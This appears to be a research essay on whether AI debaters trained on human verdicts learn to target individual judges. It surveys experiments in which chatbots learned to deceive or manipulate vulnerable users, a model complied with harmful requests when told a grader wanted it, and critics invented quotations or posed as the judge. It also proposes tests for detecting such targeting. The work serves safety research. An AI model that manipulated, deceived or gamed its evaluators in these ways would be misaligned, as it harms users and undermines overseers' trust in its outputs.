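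Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the reward model fits the data as well as possible, its predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual one. If r is the reward and σ is the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula, then for an answer y

Borda count of y = average over alternatives z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

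The right-hand side increases with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any score to any answer.

In the example with four judges, evidence wins 55% of debates on average and moral appeals win 51.25%. If the debates contain no clue about who is judging, the reward model scores evidence higher even in debates that Dev would have decided. A debater that recognized Dev and switched to a moral appeal would lose reward, so training gives it no incentive to learn to recognize Dev, however obvious the cues in its own input.

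Averaging can also favor a style that most judges don't rank first. Suppose three of five judges rank evidence first, plain prose second and moral appeals last. The other two rank plain prose first, moral appeals second and evidence last. Evidence has a Borda count of 60% and plain prose 70%, so the reward model scores plain prose higher, even though most judges would choose evidence over it. Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers over those that some people love and others hate, as Halpern and colleagues explain, so it works against Dev's moral appeals.

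This averaging happens separately for each prompt, so a reward model can still learn Dev's taste on medical questions if Dev judges enough of them. The number of Dev's verdicts limits how accurately the reward model learns his taste, but no longer limits how often the debater can practice exploiting it.

A prompt can also indicate what someone wants to hear without identifying them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if raters favor answers that affirm a stance, the learned reward will favor agreement. A single reward model can therefore reward opposite answers to two people who state opposite opinions, even with no other information about them.

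Judges' comments could have a similar effect if the reward model reads the whole transcript. Michael and colleagues suggest training an AI judge on human verdicts, then training debaters against it while still letting it ask questions during the debate. If the AI judge learned to write both comments and verdicts from human examples, it might sometimes write a comment typical of Dev and then decide as Dev would. The debater could learn to respond to Dev's tastes in those debates even though Dev was no longer judging.

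## Have models learned to target particular raters without being told who they are?

Models have learned to treat different kinds of people differently when training rewarded it, even without being told what each kind would reward. The main experiments trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings and didn't involve debate. They are good evidence that a model can learn to recognize a type of rater, but weaker evidence that it can learn to recognize a particular person.

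### Training on thumbs-up ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a chatbot on its users' ratings instead of on comparisons by paid labelers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to simulate the users.

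The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains a model to make answers marked good more likely and answers marked bad less likely. It doesn't require pairs of answers to the same question. In each round, the chatbot held a batch of new conversations, and the simulated users rated them from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and discarded the rest. They trained the chatbot on these examples and used the updated version in the next round. They stopped when the ratings leveled off.

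The experiment had four settings, each with a way to earn good ratings by behaving badly.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user is struggling with a habit such as gambling or smoking | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that it worked, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks so that the user tries it |
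| Political questions | A user's question reveals their political views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

At first, all the users rewarded these replies. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well almost everywhere. Three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful action always had a good experience.

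### Targeting 2% of users

In the therapy-talk setting, the researchers then made only some users exploitable. These users gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged their habit, while the others preferred sound advice. Before each conversation, the chatbot received notes about the user, presented as memories of earlier sessions. The notes covered the user's age, job, problem and character, but didn't mention ratings. They implied that exploitable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

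Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers also made up two users who differed only in their character traits. The same trained model encouraged one user's habits and gave the other sound advice.

The training method may have increased this small group's influence. If exploitable users gave the highest ratings, their 2% of the conversations could supply up to 32% of the positive examples, because the researchers kept only the top sixteenth. Debate training that used every verdict wouldn't give a rare judge this extra weight.

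Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained with 10% exploitable users to reason in writing before it replied. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. The model had not written out its reasoning during training, and the researchers had to push it hard to explain its motives, so these explanations may not reflect how it chose its replies. Still, they suggest that a debater's written reasoning might not reveal that it was targeting a judge.

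### Why safeguards and standard tests missed the behavior

The researchers first tried adding ordinary safety-training data to every round, but this did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter had trouble recognizing this subtler tactic, even though they had told it that users couldn't see the errors.

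A filter would have even more trouble detecting targeting in debate. Encouraging someone's gambling looks wrong to an outsider, but an argument that uses stories looks acceptable whether or not the debater chose them to please Dev.

Standard tests also failed to reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues tested their models on two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language. Models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the model trained with 2% exploitable users showed no difference. The benchmarks probably missed the behavior because their questions didn't contain the cues that triggered it. Adding safety data improved the scores but didn't fix the chatbot's behavior in therapy conversations. Testing the models on conversations like those in training worked better, at least when the harm was obvious.

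### Which cues were enough?

A model might guess that a gullible person wants encouragement, because the two ideas are related. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with other cues and made half the users exploitable.

In one version, the only cue was the user's favorite color. Exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the notes showed this through details such as a lucky red armband or a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned to exploit the users who liked red, and it learned faster than when the notes described users as gullible. The researchers suggest that describing a user as gullible may have made the chatbot more careful, so it tried harmful replies less often.

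The color experiment is especially relevant to debate because liking red has no natural connection to wanting encouragement. The chatbot had to learn the connection from ratings, just as a debater would have to learn from verdicts that moral appeals work better on medical questions. But color separated the two groups perfectly, while in the earlier example a medical topic raised the probability that Dev was judging to only 50%.

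Other versions removed the notes, leaving the chatbot with only the user's messages. When the wording made the user's type fairly clear, the chatbot again learned faster than it had with the notes. With more ambiguous wording, it struggled to tell users apart in conversations with one reply but had no trouble in those with two.

In the hardest version, both types of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others. If a debater recognized Dev this well, it would use moral appeals in 75% of Dev's debates and 20% of the other judges' debates. In the earlier example, this would raise its overall win rate by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for perfect recognition. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on how common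 exploitable users are, so a debater might switch styles less often if Dev judged few debates.

### An earlier example from recommender systems

Researchers had already shown that a recommender system can learn about a person while interacting with them and use what it learns. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023), a simulated system recommended 30 political articles to each user, one at a time, and earned a reward for every click. Each article came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source.

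There were five simulated users. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side made left- and right-wing users more likely to click on articles from their own side later. The system didn't know who the user was and had only a running count of how many articles it had recommended from each source and how many of them the user had clicked.

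The system learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it began by recommending mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's preferences. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks but strengthened the user's preference for the left. In the second half, it recommended mostly left-wing articles and collected the clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and gave the centrist user mostly centrist articles.

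This training resembled a persistent judge pool because the system repeatedly encountered the same five users. But when Kasirzadeh and Evans tested it on four new users with different preferences, it used the same strategy. It had learned to respond to patterns of clicks, which also worked on the new users.

The simulation was very simple, and the researchers had built the polarizing effect into it. A basic rule earned similar rewards by recommending articles at random for the first third of the session and then only from the source that had done best. A system could therefore do well by learning what a user liked, without changing the user's preferences.

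A debater could do something similar if the judge reported a probability for each answer during the debate, rather than only a final verdict. It could try statistics in its first speech and stories in its second, then continue with whichever raised the probability of its answer more. This would work even with a judge it had not faced before.

Companies now train recommender systems on feedback from real people. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one for the Chinese video app Kuaishou and argues that direct user feedback reduces the risk of reward hacking because it reflects people's real preferences. In an online test, time spent in the app rose by 0.299% with user feedback and 0.269% with a reward model. But the therapy experiment shows that a model can exploit the users themselves, so more time in the app could mean that users were either satisfied or exploited.

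### Larger models and subtler cues

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four chatbot settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used a different algorithm, GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each message and learns from how their ratings compare. Half the users were exploitable. For each model, they measured how much more harmful its replies were to exploitable users than to the others, and recorded the largest gap during training.

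In therapy talk, the character notes again described the users as insecure and easy to persuade. Larger models generally exploited these users less, with a correlation of −0.84 between a model's size and its gap. (This correlation compares rankings, and −1 would mean that every larger model had a smaller gap.)

In action advice and political questions, the chatbot had to infer the user's type from their writing. Exploitable users who asked for action advice sounded as if they wanted approval, and those who asked political questions seemed firmly attached to their political views. Larger models exploited users more in these two settings, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72.

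To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the action-advice setting in stages. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to stop larger models from exploiting users more than smaller ones did. The pattern came close to that of therapy talk only when the researchers also described the users' vulnerability openly and removed the differences in writing style. They concluded that larger models respond more cautiously to clear signs of vulnerability but are also better at detecting and exploiting a user's tone.

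The researchers found that safety training, rather than size, had protected users in therapy conversations. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it developed gaps about as large as those in the smallest chat models. In debate, safety training does little to discourage a model from using stories or statistics, and the cues would usually be indirect, so larger models might be more likely to target judges.

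However, the writing-style cues were artificially strong. The users' original messages were too similar for the experiment, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some of them to make the differences clearer. They also tested only 11 models, all much smaller than today's leading ones.

Models may adapt to people's vulnerabilities even without being trained on their feedback. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) gave 15 AI assistants sales goals and had them talk to customers. When the goal was stated openly, nine open-source models took advantage of customers who mentioned distress more often than of similar customers who didn't, by 6.7 percentage points. For customers who mentioned money trouble, the difference was 10.4 points. One newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, almost never followed the sales goals. A debater told only to win might also adapt to a judge's comments before any training,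 so researchers would need to test it both before and after.

### A user who claims to be a grader

A model can learn to change its behavior for a particular grader if the grader says they are one. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on harmful requests it would normally refuse. Half of these requests began with the user claiming to be one of the model's graders, who gave low scores to cautious or partial answers. Training rewarded the model for complying when the request included this claim and penalized it for complying otherwise.

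By the end of training, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of new harmful requests that included the claim and to fewer than 1% of those without it. It also complied when the researchers reworded the claim. In the written reasoning before 94% of its harmful answers, the model cited the grader's preference as a reason to comply.

Partway through training, the model was less selective and also complied with up to a third of the requests without the claim. A debater might similarly use a style with every judge at first, then learn to use it only with those who like it.

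This was one training run with one model, and the task was much easier than identifying a judge. The user stated both the role and the preference, and the model saw each training request with and without the claim. A debater would have to work out who was judging, or at least what kind of judge, and learn that judge's preferences from wins and losses.

### Learning a type or a person

Williams and colleagues used a new starting situation for every conversation, so the chatbot couldn't have learned about any individual by talking to them repeatedly. It learned what exploitable users had in common, such as signs of dependence or a liking for red, and applied this to new users.

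This distinction affects how much protection a large judge pool offers. As in the earlier example with 1,000 judges, those who share a taste can together decide enough debates for a debater to learn it. The therapy experiment suggests that such a group can be small, since the chatbot learned to target just 2% of its users. If 20 of the 1,000 judges liked moral appeals, and using them raised a debater's chance of winning those judges' debates by 30 percentage points, its overall win rate would rise by only 0.6 points. Even so, the debater might learn to target those judges.

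A large pool therefore makes individual judges harder to learn, but a debater can still learn types of judges. With a small pool, it could learn both. If Dev decides 2,000 debates and always gives the same cue, the debater has as much opportunity to learn what that cue means as if 2,000 similar people had each judged once, because training works the same way whether the cue comes from one person or many. So the color experiment gives some reason to expect that a debater could learn an individual judge's tastes if the judge gave a clear enough cue.

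Real judges would probably be harder to learn than the simulated users, because their cues would be less reliable and their verdicts noisier. In the chatbot experiments, each rating was an average over the scores the language model might have given, which removed the randomness of picking a single score.

None of these experiments trained a model on the verdicts of real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. The study is evidence that models can exploit weaknesses people share, but not that they can exploit one person's tastes.

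Williams and colleagues think that paid labelers are harder to target than users because a model usually knows nothing about the labeler who will score its answer. It can learn only what works on labelers in general. They think the main exception is labelers who talk to the model themselves, as in Anthropic's 2022 project. A debate judge who asks questions also talks to the model directly.

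## Does an opposing debater prevent judge-specific targeting?

In the therapy experiment, no one else took part in the chatbots' conversations with users, so nobody could point out that the chatbots' advice was bad. A debater always faces an opponent who wins by making the judge doubt what the debater has said. Supporters of debate hope this will keep debaters from winning with empty appeals. But the opponent also has to please the judge, and may appeal to the same tastes as the debater.

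An opponent can cancel the advantage a debater gains by playing to a judge's taste, but the incentive to do it can remain. In experiments with a single model judge, adding an opponent stopped some ways of exploiting the judge and introduced others. None of the experiments described here trained debaters with several recurring judges, so they can't show whether debaters would learn to tell judges apart.

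### If both debaters know the judge

Suppose Dev judges two debaters with equally good arguments, adding one point for stories and subtracting one for statistics. The Bradley-Terry formula gives one debater's chance of winning against an opponent who uses plain prose or stories.

| The debater uses | Opponent uses plain prose | Opponent uses stories |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 27% | 12% |
| Plain prose | 50% | 27% |
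| Stories | 73% | 50% |

If both tell stories, each wins half the time, just as if both had used plain prose. But a debater that gave up stories while its opponent kept telling them would win only 27%. Both sides therefore have reason to go on telling Dev stories, even though neither wins more often as a result. (This is why win rates in self-play can hide targeting.)

The opponent may still protect the verdict by using the same tactic. Suppose one side has a sounder case, worth one extra point with any judge. The sounder case wins 73% of the time if both sides use plain prose or if both tell stories to Dev. If only the other side has learned to tell Dev stories, the sounder case wins just 50% of the time. Self-play helps because both sides can use anything the model has learned about Dev.

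However, the two appeals cancel out only if both sides can use Dev's taste equally well. A false answer may make a better story than the true one. If speeches have a word limit, a debater with a lot of real evidence also has to cut more of it to fit in a story.

The greater hope is that the opponent will expose the appeal and stop it from working. The original case for debate was that lies are harder to tell than to refute, but a story that pleases Dev doesn't have to contain a lie. The opponent can then only argue that the story is irrelevant. If this objection takes half a point off the storyteller's score, the storyteller still wins 62% of debates against plain prose. If it takes off a point and a half, the storyteller wins only 38%, so telling stories no longer helps.

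Dev likes stories, so he may be the judge least likely to accept an objection to one. Anna, who dislikes them, would probably welcome it. Debaters could then learn which objections each judge accepts, which would be another form of judge-specific targeting. An opponent could also object to the other side's story and then tell one of its own.

### Training with and without an opponent

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent makes a fixed judge harder to exploit. A Gemini model acted as a solver, writing solutions to competition-style math problems. The same model also acted as a critic, arguing that the solutions were wrong. A weaker Gemini model then judged whether the solver's final answer was correct. In these runs, the researchers used the right answers only to measure accuracy.

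A solver trained without a critic kept gaining reward while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers gave a peak of 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy.

The solver that trained alone learned to insert comments that posed as the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. During training, the judge's written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver that trained with a critic didn't develop these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

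The comparison isn't perfectly even because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the apparent resistance to exploitation could therefore come from slower learning. The experiment also covered only math, where a critic can often point to a definite mistake. Kenton and colleagues expect a model judge to have more trouble detecting persuasive but unsound arguments on subjective questions, where personal taste would also have more influence.

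The critic had to learn alongside the solver to be useful. In preliminary tests, debate with an untrained critic did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse. If this also applies to learning a judge's tastes, an opponent that hasn't learned what sways Dev may offer little protection against a debater that has.

### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic also exploited the judge's bias toward length. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all problems. Accuracy collapsed in these runs, according to a blog post about the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

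Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented the collapse but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. The researchers could write this rule because they had noticed what the judge liked. A word limit wouldn't stop a debater from choosing stories for Dev and statistics for Anna, and developers who hadn't noticed those preferences wouldn't know what to restrict.

Instructions didn't keep the critic honest either. In one version, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and criticize only significant flaws, while in another it was instructed to make the strongest case against every solution. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, whichever instructions it had received. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems.

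The critic's tactics became cruder when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic invented quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and used capital letters for emphasis. When the researchers let the solver reply, it adopted the same kind of appeal, using capitals, bold type and accusations of its own.

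The reply still made the weakened judge's verdicts more accurate, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. An extra turn can evidently give a judge useful information even when both debaters also use it to bluster.

In another test, the critic learned to label fixed solutions accurately as right or wrong. But when the researchers rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. Similarly, a debater could notice that its opponent was tailoring its arguments to Dev's taste and still fail to convince Dev that this was a problem.

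Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which a model also proposed and criticized math solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge grew worse during training, but the solutions still became more accurate. Correct solutions were presumably still more likely to survive criticism than wrong ones, so training rewarded the solver for accuracy even though the critic was misleading the judge.

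In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues say they would deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They therefore don't mind if the critic lies, as long as its attacks make the first answer more accurate. Discarding the rest would also remove any speech that a debater had adapted to a judge's comments. But the solver could still tailor its first answer to cues in the question, such as a medical topic. Because the solver and critic share weights, a habit learned as the critic could also carry over to the solver.

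In both experiments, the debaters adapted to one persistent judge, so pool-level overfitting and judge-specific targeting can't be distinguished, because that judge's preferences are also the pool's average. If a second judge had preferred short critiques, the researchers could have checked whether the critic learned to write long ones for the first judge and short ones for the second.

### Is it the rebuttal that helps?

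An opponent gives the judge a case for the other answer and criticizes the debater's arguments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) compared debates with a format that had only the two opposing cases. They trained small Llama models to argue about short stories. The judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's expected confidence in its answer at the end of the debate.

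Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. The researchers found no such improvement when they trained models to argue alone for an assigned answer. But when the judge read one of these solo arguments for each answer, most of the accuracy gap between solo arguments and debates disappeared. The models could not rebut each other in this setup because neither had seen the other's argument.

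Much of the benefit of an opponent may therefore come from letting the judge compare two cases, with rebuttals adding less. This fits the idea that appeals to a judge's taste can cancel out even if nobody points them out. However, as the models became more persuasive, the judge's accuracy increased on debates but not on paired one-sided cases. Rebuttals, or training to make them, may matter more as debaters improve.

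The judge in this experiment was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts from two earlier studies. This one model judged every debate, so the debaters had no reason to distinguish between the people who gave those verdicts.

One of the two earlier studies, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), made debaters more persuasive without further training. In the strongest version, a debater wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another model picked the one it rated most likely to persuade the judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate when a more persuasive model argued alone.

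The improvement in debate also appeared with model judges whose preferences the researchers hadn't used to select the arguments, so the selected arguments must have appealed to more than one judge's taste. Still, Khan and colleagues found that different judges produced different ratings of the debaters, even from the same debates. This could mean that debaters can still tailor arguments to a judge, but the judges also differed in accuracy, and a difference in ability can change the ratings even when tastes are the same.

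Choosing among 16 drafts puts much less pressure on a judge's weaknesses than training does. It also leaves the debater's weights unchanged, so the debater can't learn a judge's tastes this way over many debates.

Before its main experiment, the same study recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based partly on how often they agreed with each other. Removing some of the judges with unusual tastes should make targeting individual judges less rewarding.

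### When people debate before each other

The other earlier study, by Michael and colleagues, is the closest human example of a persistent judge pool. In 2023, 19 people at New York University served as both debaters and judges. They held 413 sessions, 250 with human debaters and the rest with GPT-4 in that role. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates between people, compared with 74% of sessions where one person argued alone.

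Twelve of the participants belonged to the university's debate team and six were researchers on the project, so many of them probably knew each other. The debating platform hid their identities until they completed a feedback form at the end of each session. But a debater might still have recognized a teammate from the judge's comments and probabilities.

The participants had little opportunity to learn each other's tastes through the debates themselves. The 154 human debates had two debaters each and the 96 solo sessions had one, which makes 404 encounters between a human debater and a judge. A group of 19 people allows 342 pairings of a debater with a judge, so the average pair met only slightly more than once. Some people worked much more than others, so certain pairs would have met more often.

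The feedback form asked participants whether they knew or could guess who else had been in the session, and gave them a list of names to choose from. The answers could have shown how often debaters recognized their judges, but Michael and colleagues don't include them in their results. One published transcript may hint at recognition. In it, a debater mentioned "poking" the judge and suspected that the judge had turned off notifications from Slack, a messaging app, and the judge replied that they had noticed. The transcript doesn't show whether the poke revealed who had sent it.

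Debaters could adapt to a judge without knowing who the judge was. At the start of the same session, for example, the judge asked for quotations with no gaps, and the debater promised to provide them. Michael and colleagues also note that debaters may sometimes need to infer a judge's situation and goals from implicit cues, such as when a question is ambiguous. They warn that a debater could use this ability to steer the judge toward a misleading interpretation.

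The participants met regularly to discuss sessions that had gone wrong. One lesson for judges in solo sessions was not to believe debaters just because they engaged with the judge's questions. The participants also developed shared norms during the study. For example, judges usually voted against anyone they caught in an obvious lie, although the researchers hadn't told them to. Such norms make judges more alike, so a debater gains less from recognizing individual judges.

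The transcripts show that pointing out an opponent's error can help the wrong answer. In one debate, the person defending the wrong answer pointed out that the honest debater had misread part of the story. The judge took the misreading as the honest debater's second lie and said it was reason enough to vote for the other side. In another debate, one participant spent an entire speech asking the judge to vote for them because it would make them happy, and the judge voted for the opponent.

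Judges chose the wrong answer in only about 25 of the human debates. Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of these mistakes to the honest debater failing to use important evidence, 29% to the dishonest debater exploiting a false intuition, and 8% to rhetoric or style. A mistake could have several causes. Rhetoric and style weren't the main problem in these debates, but the human debaters had practiced under these rules for months at most. A model can train on many thousands of debates and try tactics they never thought of.

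### How far can rhetoric move human judges?

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested deliberate rhetorical manipulation. They used language models to write 68 debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used one of four tactics: emphasizing information from early in the debate, writing at greater length, using logical fallacies, or adding jargon. The side using the tactic had the true answer in some debates and the false answer in others.

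Each of 369 people judged one debate. Manipulation moved their choices toward the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own.

The researchers created each manipulated debate by rewriting one side's arguments and leaving the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not object to the jargon, point out the fallacy, or copy the tactic. The experiment shows that having an opposing case doesn't make people immune to rhetoric, but an opponent that adapted might reduce the effect.

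The researchers had also tested the manipulated debates on six model judges and kept only those that moved at least one judge toward the manipulated side and none away from it. The 8.6-point effect may therefore be larger than that of ordinary rhetoric. But a debater in training also keeps the tactics that work on its judge, and would have far more attempts to find them.

Some evidence suggests that exposing the manipulation would help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But participants answered the question about bias only after voting. Those who had already rejected a side's argument may have been more willing to call it biased, so noticing the manipulation may not have caused the difference. Only 30% of participants identified the manipulated side. An opponent that pointed out the tactic might raise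 that figure, but it could also make the same accusation against an honest argument.

Each person judged only one debate, so the experiment can measure average susceptibility to rhetoric but not individual tastes. Suppose jargon made half of all judges 25 points more likely to choose a side and the other half 8 points less likely. The average effect would be 8.5 points, almost the same as the overall result. A debater that always used jargon would gain those 8.5 points, while one that recognized each judge and used jargon only with the first group would gain an average of 12.5.

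The result would also look much the same if jargon moved everyone by 8.5 points, and then recognizing the judge would add nothing. Liu and colleagues didn't tailor any debates to individual participants, and they suggest that personalization would create more opportunities for manipulation.

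## How could one tell whether debaters had learned their individual judges?

To find out what a debater has learned about its judges, researchers need to freeze its weights and measure how often it wins before each judge against a fixed opponent. Win rates from self-play can't be used for this. When the same model argues both sides, each win for one copy is a loss for the other, so its average win rate is 50% before every judge, however much it has learned about that judge.

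A steady win rate can hide learning if the solver and critic improve together, so Kenton and colleagues paired each saved version of the solver with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The solver improved against a fixed critic for about the first 40% of training, and the critic improved against a fixed solver for roughly the first 25%. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the fully trained debater won 82.5% of debates against the version from before self-play.

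A debater that beats an older version of itself could just have become better at arguing, which helps before any judge. Evidence that it targets individual judges has to come from changing the judge or the cues to who is judging. The opponent shouldn't receive any of these cues, because its own appeals to the judge could cancel out the debater's.

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each debater should argue both sides of every question. Khan and colleagues did this and had model judges read each debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped, because such judges can favor whoever comes first or last.

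### Comparing training judges with new judges

One test compares a debater's win rates with its training judges to its win rates with judges not used in training. Arnesen and colleagues ran a version of this test, using GPT-4o as the new judge. Across several saved versions of the debater, win rates with the training judge and with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98. For models trained to argue alone, the correlation was only 0.51. The researchers suggested that these models had learned what convinced their own particular judge.

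However, a debater's win rates before two judges can be highly correlated even when the gap between them is large. Suppose three successive versions of a debater win 50%, 60% and 70% of debates before the training judge, but 50%, 52% and 54% before a new one. The correlation is 1, although most of the improvement didn't carry over to the new judge. Arnesen and colleagues' two judges were also both versions of GPT-4, so they may have shared some preferences.

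Researchers should look at the gap in win rates between judges, but a gap can appear even if the debater hasn't learned its judge. For example, a noisier judge moves every win rate toward 50%. To check for this, researchers can run the same comparison on a debater that was never trained with any of the judges. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), seven model judges each decided a tournament among the same four off-the-shelf models, and six produced the same ranking. Changing the judge may therefore matter little when the debaters haven't been trained to please one, though win rates can change considerably even when rankings stay the same.

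Even a real gap doesn't show that the debater recognizes anyone, because pool-level overfitting produces one too.

The absence of a gap doesn't prove good behavior either, since the policies that Liu and colleagues trained against small reasoning judges also fooled larger judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a check for this problem in which researchers withhold the correct answers from both the judge and the policy, then compare how often the judge accepts the policy's answers with how often those answers are correct. If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while accuracy stays at 60%, the policy has become more convincing without becoming more correct. In debate, researchers could track how often the trained debater wins when it defends the wrong answer.

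### Swapping the judges

To test whether a debater recognizes its judges, researchers can give it Anna's usual cues, such as a question typed in her style, and show the resulting speeches to both Anna and Dev. They then repeat the debate with Dev's cues, asking the same question and keeping the same opponent. A debater that recognized both judges would use evidence when given Anna's cues and moral appeals when given Dev's, matching their tastes in the earlier example.

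| Cues given to the debater | Win rate before Anna | Win rate before Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's | 60% | 40% |
| Dev's | 45% | 70% |

The matching advantage is the average benefit of giving a judge the speeches prepared for that judge:

(0.60 + 0.70 − 0.45 − 0.40) / 2 = 0.225, or 22.5 percentage points

This calculation rules out two other explanations. If the speeches prepared for Dev were better and won 10 points more before every judge, one matched and one mismatched figure would rise equally, and the result would stay the same. If Dev were harder to persuade with any speech, that would cancel out too. A debater that always used evidence would win 60% before Anna and 40% before Dev whichever cues it received, so its matching advantage would be zero. A debater that had drifted toward the most recent judge would also have a matching advantage of zero.

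The matching advantage is larger than the debater's overall gain from recognizing judges, which was 7.5 points in that example, because the swap gives Anna and Dev equal weight and counts a benefit for both. In the full pool, recognition helps only in Dev's quarter of the debates. Results for separate pairs of judges are also more informative than one average. Swapping Anna with Boris, for example, would produce no advantage because they have the same taste.

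*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) used a similar comparison to measure how much game-playing agents depended on their training partners. The researchers trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then mixed agents from different runs. In one laser-tag game, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44 points on average and mixed pairs scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. The loss was 71.7% on a larger map and under 3% in two other games that required little coordination. Each of these agents had learned with a single partner, but a debater is one model facing several judges. It can therefore show a matching advantage only by responding to cues about which judge it faces.

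A positive result doesn't necessarily mean the debater is exploiting anyone. If Dev asks what a medical term means and the debater explains it, the explanation will help Dev more than Anna, who already knows the term. Researchers would need to check whether speeches prepared for a judge also make that judge's verdicts less accurate.

### Changing one cue at a time

A matching advantage doesn't show which cues the debater used to identify the judge. To find out, researchers can keep the debate question the same, change one cue and see whether the speeches change. They might add capital letters to Dev's typed questions, remove the date or reverse the result of the previous debate. If the share of speeches with moral appeals falls from 70% to 30% when capitals are added to Dev's questions, the debater was using the missing capitals as a cue.

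Deleting a cue can change the speeches simply because the input looks strange. Scrambling the cue by giving each debate the typing style of a randomly chosen judge may work better. Cues can also be redundant. If both Dev's typing and the date identify him, removing either one may have no effect, so researchers should also remove them together.

Eshuijs and colleagues changed their chatbot's cues in stages and retrained the models after each change, so their method shows which cues a model can learn to use. Finding out which cues a debater has already learned to use requires changing its input without training it further. Their changes were also cumulative, so a later change might have had a different effect without the earlier ones.

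This test is easy to run because it needs no verdicts, only enough speeches to distinguish a real change from the debater's normal variation. But it can't show whether the change in style wins more debates. It also depends on including the right cues, which were probably missing from the benchmarks Williams and colleagues used.

### Predicting the judge from the debater

Researchers who don't know which features of a speech to look for can train a classifier to predict the judge from the debater's speeches. If it succeeds on new debates in which the judges all heard the same questions, the speeches must differ in some way from judge to judge. If the questions differed, the classifier could identify a judge from the topic alone, for example because that judge heard most of the debates about medicine. The difference between speeches might be harmless, as when a debater copies a judge's spelling.

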